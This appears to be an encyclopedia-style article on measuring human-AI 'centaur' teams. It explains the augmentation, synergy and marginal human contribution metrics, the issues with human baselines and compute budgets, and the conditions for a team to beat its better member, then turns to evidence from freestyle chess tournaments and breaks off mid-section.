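# Human-AI teams as a measure of AI capability

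## Scoring a person, an AI and the two together

A centaur team is a person and an AI system that work on the same task and produce one joint result, such as a diagnosis, a program or a proof. Researchers compare these teams with people and AI systems working alone, partly to learn whether the combination is worth having and partly because the usual test of an AI system leaves the person out. A system's score on such a test doesn't determine how well a person will do with its help. If the system answers 73% of the questions correctly, a person who copies every answer will also get 73%. Someone who catches the system's mistakes will do better, and someone who overrules it when it is right will do worse, possibly worse than they would have done with no help.

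The name "centaur", after the half-human, half-horse creature of Greek myth, comes from chess. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, who had already lost to a machine, played a match in which both players could consult a computer. *Scaling Artificial Intelligence for Digital Wargaming in Support of Decision-Making* (2024) links the centaur idea to his advice that people treat AI as a tool to combine with their own abilities.

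### Three scores and three differences

A full comparison needs three numbers from the same task, on the same scale. Write H for the average score of people alone, A for the score of the AI alone and T for the average score of the team. Then:

- augmentation = T − H
- synergy = T − max(H, A)
- marginal human contribution = T − A

Augmentation is the team's score minus the person's score alone. Marginal human contribution is the team's score minus the AI's score alone. Synergy is the team's score minus the better of those two solo scores. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a review that pools 106 experiments, makes the same three comparisons but calls marginal human contribution "AI augmentation". Many papers call positive synergy "complementarity".

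Synergy always equals the smaller of augmentation and marginal human contribution, so it is positive only when both of them are. Augmentation minus marginal human contribution equals A − H, however well the team performs. If the AI scores 18 points higher than people when each works alone, augmentation will exceed marginal human contribution by 18 points.

MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, a plain-language account of the review, illustrates the comparisons with two tasks. In one, people decided whether a hotel review was genuine or fake, and in the other they named the species of bird in a photograph. Scores are percentages of correct answers, and differences are in percentage points.

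| Task | People alone (H) | AI alone (A) | Team (T) | Augmentation | Synergy | Marginal human contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird images | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +9 | +17 |

On the hotel reviews, people were much more accurate with the AI's help than without it, but the AI was most accurate on its own. On the birds, the person and the AI together were more accurate than either alone.

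So "AI helps people" and "people help AI" are separate claims that need separate evidence. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) points out that a chess study showing that people play better with a machine has not thereby shown synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment with the reverse result of the hotel-review case, in which people edited an AI's draft summaries of online posts. People writing alone scored 5.8 out of 7 for quality, the AI alone 4.7 and the team 5.5, so the people raised the AI's score (+0.8) and the AI lowered the people's (−0.3).

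Which difference matters depends on which arrangements are available. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation is a sensible measure where law, ethics or safety requires a person to make the decision, because the AI cannot work alone there. Where an organisation can choose the person, the AI or the two together, it should care about synergy, since without it the better member alone would do as well as the team or better. Marginal human contribution helps an organisation decide whether to keep the person involved.

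All three differences share the faults of the score used to calculate them. In percentage points, the AI helped people more on the hotel reviews (14) than on the birds (9). Measured by the proportional drop in errors, it helped more on the birds. The share of wrong answers fell by nearly half on the birds, from 19% to 10%, and by about a third on the reviews, from 45% to 31%. Neither measure is the single correct one. And if a few rare errors do far more harm than the rest, as they may in radiology or bail decisions, a person who catches those errors could still be worth including even if they slightly lower the average score.

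### Where the 73% came from

Both rows of the table come from one experiment in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), which had about 25 crowdworkers in each condition of each task. The AI scored 73% in both rows because the researchers used mock answers instead of a trained model, and showed every participant 22 correct answers out of 30 (73.3%). The mock AI got 19 of 20 ordinary items right, but only 3 of 10 items from two groups that the researchers had picked as its weak spots. The researchers told participants that it was 90% accurate.

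There was no actual detector, although MIT Sloan describes the AI as the most successful detector of fake reviews. This helps the arithmetic, because A stays fixed while the task and the people's own skill vary. But the 73% is no evidence of how well real systems spot fake reviews.

Cabrera and colleagues tested two kinds of team. Some participants saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw a warning on items from the AI's weak groups, for instance that the model confused two classes 80% of the time. The team scores of 69 and 90 appear to come from the people who saw the warnings, because the confidence intervals for that group's gain over unaided people centre on 14 points for reviews and 8 for birds, close to the 14 and 9 in the table. On the birds, the team beat both of its members only when people had the warnings. People who saw only the AI's answer did significantly worse on one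 hard group, two similar woodpeckers, than people with no AI. The bird synergy of 9 points therefore comes from a person and an AI with added warnings about where the AI fails. It is also uncertain, since the interval for the gain over unaided people runs from 0 to 16 points.

In the experiment's third task, people labelled satellite images. They were about 90% accurate unaided, and the mock AI was again right 73% of the time. Neither version of the AI detectably changed their overall accuracy. So an AI with the same score brought a gain of about 14 points in one task, about 9 in another and no measurable gain in the third.

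### Solo benchmarks and human baselines

Most published figures on AI ability come from solo benchmarks, tests that an AI system takes without human help. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more use of "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI solve tasks together. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, write that researchers usually treat a problem as solved once the best system, working alone, passes a human baseline, which is people's score on the same task.

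That convention compares A with H and never measures T, so it supports few conclusions about teams. By the second identity above, the solo scores on the hotel reviews (73 for the AI and 55 for people) imply that augmentation exceeds marginal human contribution by 18 points, but they don't determine either quantity. With those same solo scores, a team score of 50 would mean that the AI had harmed people's performance (−5) and people had harmed the AI's (−23), while a team score of 80 would mean that each had helped the other (+25 and +7).

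Studies of people using chatbots often have the opposite gap. Vaccaro and colleagues found that the few experiments measuring performance with generative AI tended to report results for people alone and people with the AI, but not for the AI alone. Such a study can establish augmentation, meaning that people do better with the AI than without it, but it cannot rule out that the AI would have done better alone.

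Solo benchmarks are still useful. They are fast and cheap to run, and they measure the right thing for a system that will run unattended. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep them for screening and to reserve tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment. They object that the field often treats solo performance as the only thing worth measuring.

The human baseline is also hard to define, because people rarely work without aids such as search engines, reference books, specialist software and colleagues. Suppose that people score 55 with no aids, 65 with a search engine, and 69 with a search engine and an AI system. A researcher who uses 55 as the baseline will report an augmentation of 14 points, though 10 of them came from the search engine. By 2026 many workers also routinely use a language model, and a baseline that allows this already measures a human-AI team.

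A human baseline should therefore be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of long office tasks, states its conditions fairly explicitly. It recruited 20 people, screened them with an interview and sample tasks, and had them work as junior staff would, without a language model. The human time for each task is the average of the two shortest valid completion times. It therefore represents quick junior workers without a chatbot, and an AI that beats it has not necessarily beaten an experienced worker, or a junior one with ordinary 2026 software.

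*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge, lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time they had, and whether they could use resources such as the internet or biological design tools. Developers should also disclose any important difference between the people's test and the AI's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three developers' reports from spring 2025 against the whole standard, including the parts that don't concern baselines. It found that the reports included many of the details inconsistently and that a few were missing from all three.

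### Equal budgets

Stating the tools is half of a fair comparison. The other half is stating how much of everything each side could spend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* puts this in the form of a production function, the economist's formula for how inputs turn into output:

Y = f(K, L)

Here Y is performance on the task, K is the computing budget and L is minutes of human time. People alone score f(0, L), the AI alone f(K, 0) and the team f(K, L). H, A and T are three points on one surface, and all three differences between them can change when K or L does. The lab also proposes reporting the slopes ∂f/∂L and ∂f/∂K, which are the gains from one more minute of human time and one more unit of computing.

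The AI's own score varies greatly with K. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with budgets ten to a thousand times the usual ones, measured in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, they allowed 5 million tokens per attempt, compared with a typical published limit of 64,000. Scores on that benchmark and on hard mathematics and command-line tasks kept rising well past the usual limits, while other benchmarks showed weaker gains. Newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets. The researchers compare using a single tight budget to testing a human expert "under severe time pressure".

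If the AI alone gets one short attempt while the team can query it all afternoon, A comes out too low and the person gets credit for gains that extra computing would have produced. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing models at matched budgets over a wide range, and the same rule suits comparisons between an AI and a team. Feedback is part of the budget too. In one of their two set-ups, the software told the model after each submission whether it was right, and the model could submit up to 999 times. Comparing that score with that of a person who sat the test once, without feedback, would be unfair to the person.

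The phrase "equal budgets" is ambiguous, because a team that spends K and L spends more than either member does alone. Suppose the team uses $5 of computing and an hour of someone's time at $50. Comparing the team with an AI given $5 of computing tests whether the hour added anything. Comparing it with an AI given $55 of computing tests whether the hour added more than another $50 of computing would have. A team can pass the easier first test but fail the second, so a claim of synergy should state which comparison was used.

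Money works as a common unit here because both inputs have a price. Time is harder to use as one. *RAIL* (2026), a benchmark of listening tasks, measures how accuracy grows with effort for people and for models. It measures human effort in seconds of thinking, after subtracting the length of the audio clip, and model effort in reasoning tokens. It assumes no exchange rate between the two, which seems right because the seconds that a token takes depend on the hardware and on how many copies of the model run at once.

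Researchers should be equally open about how they choose tasks. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding benchmark, selects tasks that current AI agents mostly fail and that are inefficient to do by hand. This is a reasonable way to study cooperation, but it lowers both solo scores, and a large synergy on such tasks does not carry over to programming in general.

The hotel-review and bird figures hold the tasks and the AI's accuracy constant, but not time. Cabrera and colleagues recorded how long people spent on each item but found the data too erratic to use, probably because crowdworkers take breaks and look for other jobs while they work. It is unknown whether the people who reached 90% on the birds also spent longer on each picture.

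## When a team can beat its better member

On average, the teams in Vaccaro and colleagues' review scored below their better member. For questions with a right answer, simple accounting shows how easily this happens and what a team needs to avoid it.

Give the same questions to the person and the AI separately, and sort the questions by who got them right. Let b be the share that both got right, a the share that only the AI got right, h the share that only the person got right, and n the share that neither did. The AI's score is then A = b + a, and the person's is H = b + h. Now let them answer together. Where only the AI was right, the team keeps the AI's answer in a fraction r of cases. Where only the person was right, it keeps the person's answer in a fraction s. Assume that the team never drops an answer that both members had right, and never finds a right answer that neither had. Its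 score is

T = b + a·r + h·s

and its margin over the AI, the marginal human contribution, is

T − A = h·s − a·(1 − r)

The team beats the AI when h·s is larger than a·(1 − r), meaning that the person's good overrides (replacing a wrong AI answer with their own right one) outnumber their bad ones (replacing a right AI answer with their own wrong one). This is also the condition for synergy if the AI is the better member. If the person is better, synergy requires a·r to exceed h·(1 − s). By this count, bad overrides outnumbered good ones by 4 in every 100 hotel reviews in Cabrera and colleagues' experiment, while good ones outnumbered bad ones by 17 in every 100 bird pictures.

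In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) build a theory of yes-or-no decisions from the same pieces. The person, the AI and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations, or "reliance patterns". From these they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for synergy. The assumption above corresponds to one they call agreement, under which the team gives any answer that both members give.

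### A stronger AI leaves less to add

Suppose the person is right 70% of the time and sticks to their answer half the time when they are right and the AI is wrong (s = 0.5). Here are two possible AI partners, with shares and scores given as percentages of all questions.

| | AI scores 85 | AI scores 95 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both right (b) | 63 | 68 |
| Only the AI right (a) | 22 | 27 |
| Only the person right (h) | 7 | 2 |
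| Neither right (n) | 8 | 3 |
| Gain from good overrides (h·s) | 3.5 | 1 |
| Value that r must exceed | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Team score with perfect choices | 92 | 97 |

With the weaker AI, correctly overriding the AI adds 3.5 points. The team therefore beats the AI alone if it loses fewer than 3.5 of the 22 points that only the AI had right, or about one in six. With the stronger AI, it must lose fewer than one in 27.

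The condition can also be written as s/(1 − r) > a/h. The left side is how many times more likely the person is to insist on their answer when only they are right than when only the AI is. This ratio must exceed 3.1 with the weaker AI and 13.5 with the stronger one, even though the person's accuracy is the same in both cases.

Less overlap between the two members' errors would not help much, because h cannot exceed the AI's error rate, which is 5% in the second case. If the errors were statistically independent, h would be 3.5% and r would still have to exceed 0.94.

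People may also get out of the habit of correcting an AI that is much better than they are, in which case s falls along with h. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues find this effect, which they call a "dominance trap". They also find that synergy can survive some automation bias (following the AI when it is wrong) as long as the person and the AI tend to fail on different cases.

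Augmentation is much easier to achieve. As Steyvers and Kumar (2024) point out in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, a person with a more accurate AI can improve by always following it. In that case r = 1 and s = 0, so T = A.

### Knowing when to override

If a team can't tell who is right when its members disagree, and takes the AI's answer in a fixed fraction q of disagreements, then r = q and s = 1 − q, and the team's score is q·A + (1 − q)·H. This is a weighted average of the two solo scores, so it can't exceed the higher one. Synergy requires r + s > 1, so the team's choice must carry some information about who is right. If the two members are equally accurate, any such information is enough. If they aren't, it must be good enough to meet the stricter condition above.

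Human-AI teams can score higher by taking each member's confidence into account. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues had 145 people sort noisy pictures into 16 categories and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. A statistical model then combined a person's answer with a network's, neither having seen the other's. On the noisiest pictures, these pairs scored 67.4% when the model did not use either member's confidence and 74.8% when it used both. On the clearest pictures, using confidence raised the score from 90.1% to 93.3%.

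Their unusual test of complementarity compared a person plus a network with two people and with two different networks. In one respect this was better than the common test, because each side had two judgments. The mixed pair won only within a fairly narrow range, where the person and the network were about equally accurate. Within that range, a network could be less accurate than the person and still add more than a second person would.

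Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested a simpler combination rule on a task where every AI member was more accurate than the human experts. The task was to tell a real neuroscience abstract from a copy with altered results, and the AI members were three versions of Llama 2. Adding a person improved every AI-only team when the rule used confidence, but didn't reliably help when the rule ignored it. Confidence is useful only if it varies with accuracy, which is apparently why ignoring it did not hurt the mixed teams on the noisy pictures from Steyvers and colleagues, where the networks were nearly always highly confident.

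Yáñez and colleagues chose test items on which the models were only modestly better than people, and left out stronger models, because they expected the gain from teaming to disappear if one teammate was far better than the other. That expectation fits the arithmetic. Their result, from models released in 2023, is therefore weak evidence about what people add to the systems of 2026.

### The most accurate AI and the best teammate

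If the person struggles to know when to override the AI, an AI that makes this easier can help the team more than one that makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on every kind of question and cannot tell when they are right. One AI is right 85% of the time but gives every answer with the same confidence, so the person can do no better than copy it, and the team scores 85%. Another AI is right only 80% of the time, but it marks a quarter of its answers as doubtful, and all its mistakes are among them. The person accepts the unmarked 75%, which are all correct, and answers the rest alone with 70% accuracy, so the team scores 92.5%.

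Li and Steyvers (2025), in *The Importance of Metacognitive Sensitivity in Human-AI Decision-Making*, derive a general formula for a team's accuracy. Metacognitive sensitivity is how well a member's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. One measure of it is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The formula shows that a less accurate partner with higher sensitivity sometimes makes a better team, but when the person is close to guessing, the team's accuracy depends almost entirely on the AI's accuracy. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.92 with the accuracy of 4,000 simulated pairings on the noisy-picture data. A statistical rule combined the members' judgments there too, so it remains unclear whether people use an AI's confidence as effectively themselves.

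Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, got to a similar conclusion by counting effort. They compare the problem to doubles tennis, where the top-ranked singles player isn't necessarily the best partner. In their model the user either accepts the AI's answer at no cost or solves the task alone at a cost λ. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses β. If the user is right with probability p when working alone, a rational user accepts whenever the AI's confidence is at least

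p − λ/(1 + β)

The main experiments set p = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so the user accepts the AI's answer when its confidence is at least 75%. Below that threshold, the AI's accuracy doesn't affect the team's payoff because the user discards its answer. A developer can therefore give up accuracy below the threshold to gain some above it. On one artificial dataset, training a simple classifier for the team's expected payoff raised that payoff from 0.52 to about 0.6, while the classifier's accuracy fell from 86% to about 69%.

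This shows clearly that the two goals can differ, but it is poor evidence that training for teamwork helps in practice. The simulated user trusted the AI's stated confidence completely and was always right when working alone, so the team could save effort but could not be more accurate than the user. The expected utility was also calculated as if the classifier's probabilities were correct. When Bansal and colleagues scored the actual decisions instead, the new training lowered utility on all four real datasets, for both types of classifier they tried.

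*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (2026) combines an AI specialised in agreeing with people, which builds trust, with one specialised in correcting their errors. The combination raised team accuracy by up to 9% compared with a standard AI trained for its own accuracy, even though each specialised AI was less accurate than the standard one.

### Cases of different types

Even without confidence ratings, a person may know which kinds of case the AI handles badly. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022) divide cases into types and let the weight on the person's judgment vary by type. In their example, a doctor and an algorithm grade the severity of a disease from 0 to 5. The figures are average errors, measured in grades, so lower is better. The two types of patient are equally common.

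| | Doctor alone | Algorithm alone | Weight on doctor | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type 1 | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Type 2 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The doctor is worse on average, and the team still beats the algorithm. Write w for the weight on the doctor. Donahue and colleagues prove that the team beats a more accurate algorithm exactly when

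Cov(w, algorithm's error − doctor's error) > (doctor's average error − algorithm's average error) × average w

The covariance on the left measures how much the weight shifts towards the doctor on the types where the algorithm does relatively badly. The right side is the loss from giving weight to a doctor who is worse on average. In the table the two sides are 0.175 and 0.125, and the difference of 0.05 is the team's gain over the algorithm. If the errors varied less between types (1.0 and 0.5 for the doctor, 0.35 and 0.65 for the algorithm), the team would do slightly worse than the algorithm, with an error of 0.53, even with the same averages and weights.

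It follows that a team can't achieve synergy if it uses the same weight for every type, or if one member is at least as good as the other on every type. But synergy is possible even when both members find the same cases hard. In an example from Donahue and colleagues, both do worse on type 1 and the team's error is still 0.45, because the doctor's disadvantage there is so much larger.

However, the team does worse than the doctor alone on type 2 patients, for whom the error rises from 0.35 to 0.46. The model assumes that the team's error on each type of case lies between its members' errors, so any team that beats both members on average must do worse than the unaided person on at least one type.

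### Overlap, private information and new answers

Confidence and case types help the team choose between its existing answers. The team can also gain from a larger h, meaning more questions that only the person gets right. This usually requires the person to have information the AI lacks. For instance, a doctor has spoken to the patient, while the algorithm has only the record. Psychologists call the extreme version a "broken leg" case, after Paul Meehl's example of a formula that predicts whether someone will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg they have just broken.

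In the noisy-picture experiment, the answers of people and networks had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 between two people and roughly the same between two networks. Those networks were image classifiers, though. Language models learn from what people write, so their errors may overlap more with people's. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation of errors and finds that current models don't naturally meet them on several real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err differently from people had little effect.

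A single limit on the correlation between members' errors would be a misleading guide to whether a team can beat its better member. In the two worked cases above, the correlation falls from 0.21 to 0.15 as the AI improves, yet synergy gets harder to achieve. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, claim to have found such a limit for any rule that combines answers and confidence ratings, but their formula is hard to rely on. For two members who are each 80% accurate, it gives a limit of 3.2, which isn't a possible correlation, while their plain-language summary gives 0.8. They do state that the formula is exact only for members close to guessing.

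Guo and colleagues exclude discussion that produces new answers, and here the original assumption breaks down. Let g be the share of the n questions on which the members, both wrong at first, talk their way to the right answer. Let d be the share of the b questions on which they talk themselves out of it. Then

T − A = h·s + n·g − a·(1 − r) − b·d

Suppose discussion leads the team to the right answer on a quarter of the questions that both members got wrong. With the 85% AI, this adds 2 points and lowers the required r from 0.84 to 0.75. With the 95% AI, it adds only 0.75 points, and r must still exceed 0.93. The gain is also easy to lose, because b is much larger than n. The team with the 95% AI loses its whole gain if it abandons about one in ninety of the answers that both members had right. So on short questions, discussion is not an easy way around the condition. On long and open-ended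 work, neither member may have a complete answer at the start, and most of the value could come from what they produce together.

### The dispute over complementarity as a standard

Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on complementarity, which is when a team beats its better member. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue that it shouldn't be a stand-alone gold standard. They object that it has little theory behind it and that nobody can tell whether a team has achieved it until the right answers are known. They add that two poor members can achieve it and still be poor together, and that it ignores both the size of the gain and the resources needed to achieve it. They would keep complementarity as one piece of evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside others such as validation and monitoring.

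Campagner and colleagues are more optimistic and propose using their conditions as design goals and training targets. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* (Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues, 2026) also puts complementarity at the centre of its framework, which Ferrario and colleagues consider too general to guide designers.

Some of the complaints apply to any accuracy score. A model's accuracy on new cases is also unknown until the answers are in, yet people still use past accuracy as a guide. The objection about effort is harder to answer. In the 95% case above, a team with s = 0.5 can gain at most one point, and someone has to check every answer to get it. Ferrario and colleagues also observe that complementarity is impossible with a perfect AI, although a person who always defers to it is perfectly reliable. So a team that fails to beat its better member hasn't necessarily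 worked together badly, since the AI may have left nothing to correct.

### More than two members

*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) extends the theory to teams with several people and AI systems. It represents the workflow as a tree whose leaves are the members' predictions. Each junction combines two predictions into one and passes the result on. The order of these combinations can affect the final prediction. If an expert and an assistant average their estimates and then average the result with the AI's, the AI's estimate gets half the weight, but if the assistant and the AI average theirs first, the expert's gets half.

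Ferrario also uses a stricter benchmark, which requires the team to beat whichever member is best on each case rather than the member who is best on average. This raises the benchmark from 85 to 92 in one worked case and from 95 to 97 in the other. A team that only chooses between its members' answers can never beat it, so no gain from good overrides counts as complementarity. A team that averages numerical estimates can. If the true value is 100, the person estimates 90 and the AI estimates 106, the average of 98 is closer than either estimate.

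Both benchmarks are legitimate. The usual one suits the choice between using a team and using its best member alone. The stricter one is better for measuring how often the team rejects a member's right answer. With the 85% AI, r = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the team scores 86.3%, which is 1.3 points better than the AI alone, but it rejects a member's right answer on another 5.7% of the questions.

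## Chess and Go: when the human contribution mattered and when it stopped

Chess programs, usually called engines, went from weaker than the best players to clearly stronger in about ten years. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) writes that contests between champions and machines were interesting from 1994 to 2004. People teamed up with engines during and after that period, so chess provides a long record of what happens to a human-engine team as the engine improves.

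In 1998, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with both players using computers. Each had a PC with a chess engine of his choice and a database of several million games. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With the computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the engines had cancelled his advantage in calculation by protecting both players from tactical blunders. The result fits the idea that computer help narrows the gap between people, though six games is a small sample. The match can't show that either team was better than an engine, because no engine played alone.

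### Freestyle chess

That comparison became possible between 2005 and 2008, when the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored eight online "freestyle" tournaments, the PAL/CSS events. The rules allowed any kind of help, so an entrant could be one person with a laptop, several people with several computers, or an engine playing unattended.

ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that both entries running the chess supercomputer Hydra, one of them with 32 processors, were eliminated in the main section of the first Freestyle tournament. According to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*, an engine called Dieb Fritz got further without human help, but a grandmaster with a weaker machine then "completely outclassed" it.

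The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who played as ZackS. Their American chess ratings were 1685 and just under 1400. Some of their opponents were grandmasters rated 1,000 points higher, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). Under the Elo system, which predicts results from rating differences, a player rated 1,000 points lower should score about 0.3% of the available points without help. In the final, ZackS beat the Russian grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, who had help from computers and another strong player, by 2.5 to 1.5.

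Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably in his view, to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. He later told Communications of the ACM that he was sure this held "in all fields of human-machine cooperation".

### What the people did

ZackS described their methods in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They did much of the work for their decisive game against Dobrov before it began. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of games on the server's engine-only section, and he had found a strong 16th move in an old correspondence game. Opening books of the time listed the position as acceptable for Black. By move 16 ZackS had more time on the clock than they had started with, because each move added a few seconds and they were still playing from preparation.

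During the game they ran two main engines, Shredder 8 and Fritz 8, on ordinary PCs. They usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the engines agreed on them. They each then analysed different lines and compared the engines' evaluations of anything promising. They knew how each engine tended to evaluate certain kinds of position, which gave them some basis for choosing when the engines disagreed.

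ZackS also overruled the engines at move 23 against Dobrov. Nearly every engine recommended a quiet pawn move, but ZackS moved their queen because Dobrov would then have to misplace his own queen to carry out his only sensible plan. ZackS won, although that doesn't prove the engines' move was worse.

The clearest example of steering an engine into trouble comes from the final of the sixth event, described in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (Nickel, 2007). A team called Flyingfatman faced Mission Control, an entry that ran the engine Rybka on 32 processors with nobody choosing its moves. Flyingfatman led the game into a sharp, well-known opening, then played a fairly new move that took Mission Control out of its opening book. Mission Control kept playing quickly when the position required a longer search. At move 24 Flyingfatman began an attack that depended on a sacrifice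 six moves later, which was further ahead than the engine could search. Two or three moves later the engine's search reached the sacrifice, and Mission Control resigned.

The team contributed there by knowing which position to aim for and where to focus its analysis. Flyingfatman still needed an engine to check that the attack worked.

### Whether teams beat engines

*Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh and Loewenstein, 2024) states that a centaur team consistently took first place across the eight events. How impressive this is depends on how many contenders were engines playing without humans. If half were, and all contenders were equally strong, teams would win all eight events by luck about once in 256 tries. If only a quarter were, it would happen about once in ten.

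The share of entrants who let their engine play automatically was rising. Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the series, wrote in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) that about half of the 112 entrants in the sixth event's main stage did so, probably a record. Mission Control came first in that stage. Five of the ten qualifiers for the final were engine-only players, so engines alone qualified at about the same rate as teams.

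In the final, Mission Control came sixth with 4 points out of 9. The winning team scored 6, and the next three entries scored 5.5. The top four all counted as centaurs, but a person chose moves for one of them, Klosterfrau, in only two games. Klosterfrau succeeded partly because it had a strong opening book and partly because an opponent ran out of time in a drawish position. The label "centaur" therefore covered teams with anything from constant human analysis to almost none.

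"Engine alone" was an equally loose label, because people had also done useful work on Mission Control's entry before the game. Its operator, Sujay Jagannathan, had entered the previous event with similar hardware and finished second last in the final. He attributed the improvement to better opening preparation, fewer software bugs and some luck.

The second event provides the closest to a like-for-like comparison. Nickel's *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* reports that Vasik Rajlich, working with Rybka, the engine he had written, finished second, one place ahead of Rybka playing unassisted under another operator. The two entries may have run on different hardware. The winning team used Hydra. Afterwards the organisers planned to lengthen the games from 45 to 60 minutes per player so that people could contribute more constructively against the pure engines.

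Tournament placings depend on few games. ZackS won their final with one win and three draws. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), Regan ran a much larger test based on the quality of the moves. He used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to analyze 850 freestyle performances and 849 by computers alone from the same years, each with at least 100 moves. He scored them on how often the move played matched Stockfish's choice, the average error per move according to Stockfish, and the same error scaled to allow for lopsided positions.

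The two groups are nearly equal in size, so each should fill about half of the top places if they are equally good. On move-matching, freestyle performances made up 8 of the top 10, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. On the two error measures, they made up slightly less than half of the top places.

The two results are hard to reconcile if choosing the same moves as Stockfish is simply a sign of good play. A likely explanation is that freestyle teams compared several engines and often played the move the engines agreed on, which another engine would also tend to choose. The error measures are hard to compare for a different reason, which is that the games had different time limits. The top computer performances came mostly from a series of engine matches with two hours for the first 40 moves, whereas freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move.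 So the teams may have played almost as accurately as engines that had much more time.

Regan's method has one clear advantage over his earlier study, which used Rybka 3 to evaluate the moves even though many of the teams had played with earlier versions of Rybka. Stockfish 4, which he used this time, had only a distant ancestor when the tournaments were played. It spent far less time on each move than the players had, usually under 20 seconds, but Regan argues that it could still detect differences in the overall quality of play.

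The evidence favours the teams for 2005 to 2007, particularly in the first event, where they beat larger machines. It doesn't show that they had a large or stable advantage over engines with similar preparation, hardware and time.

### Process against strength

Kasparov also claimed that how a team works matters more than how well its people play chess. *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage* (Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023) tested something close to this by following 112 players through three kinds of tournament. In conventional games they played alone. In centaur games both sides could consult engines. In engine games the engines chose the moves, but people still selected and tuned the engines.

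In conventional chess, a rating 183 points higher (one standard deviation) raised a player's chance of winning by about 22 percentage points. In centaur games, a higher chess rating only very slightly reduced the risk of losing, and the rating of the player's engine had no detectable effect. Players whose earlier record in centaur events was one standard deviation better were 7.6 percentage points more likely to win. That record was unrelated to their ordinary chess rating. Players who had used a wider variety of engines also lost less often.

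This is good evidence that chess strength stopped deciding who won. It is weaker evidence for a distinct human skill, because a player's past record in centaur chess also reflects other things the player brought to each event. Krakowski and colleagues control for the engine's rating, team size and the player's number of past centaur games, but not for computing power, so a player who always brought a faster computer would seem to have a talent for teamwork. Every centaur game also had a team on both sides, so the study can't show whether teams were better than engines alone.

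ZackS's record looks less dramatic when their later games are included. By July 2007 they had played 65 rated freestyle games and stood 33rd of the 118 players on Nickel's rating list. They came 54th of 112 in the main stage of the sixth event. ChessBase reported that Cramton later qualified for the final of the eighth, so the first win wasn't just luck, but their process didn't dominate once others had seen it.

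Chess knowledge also remained useful. Three International Masters, the next title below grandmaster, qualified for the sixth final, though none of the grandmasters did. ZackS's process drew on knowledge of openings, plans and how particular engines tended to play. Its players could not calculate like grandmasters, but the engines did that for them.

### A simulated centaur

Shoresh and Loewenstein isolate one of the team's jobs, choosing between two players' moves. In place of a human, they use Maia, a neural network trained to imitate human play at the level of a strong club player rated 1900. Its partner is Leela, a network that learned chess only by playing itself. Neither network searches ahead. When they choose the same move, the team plays it, and when they disagree, a "manager" picks one of their two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against versions of the engine Stockfish, with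 a draw counting as half a win.

With partners of similar strength, Maia alone scored 40% and Leela alone 35%. Picking at random gave a score in between, as the arithmetic in the previous section suggests. Four other managers produced the interesting results.

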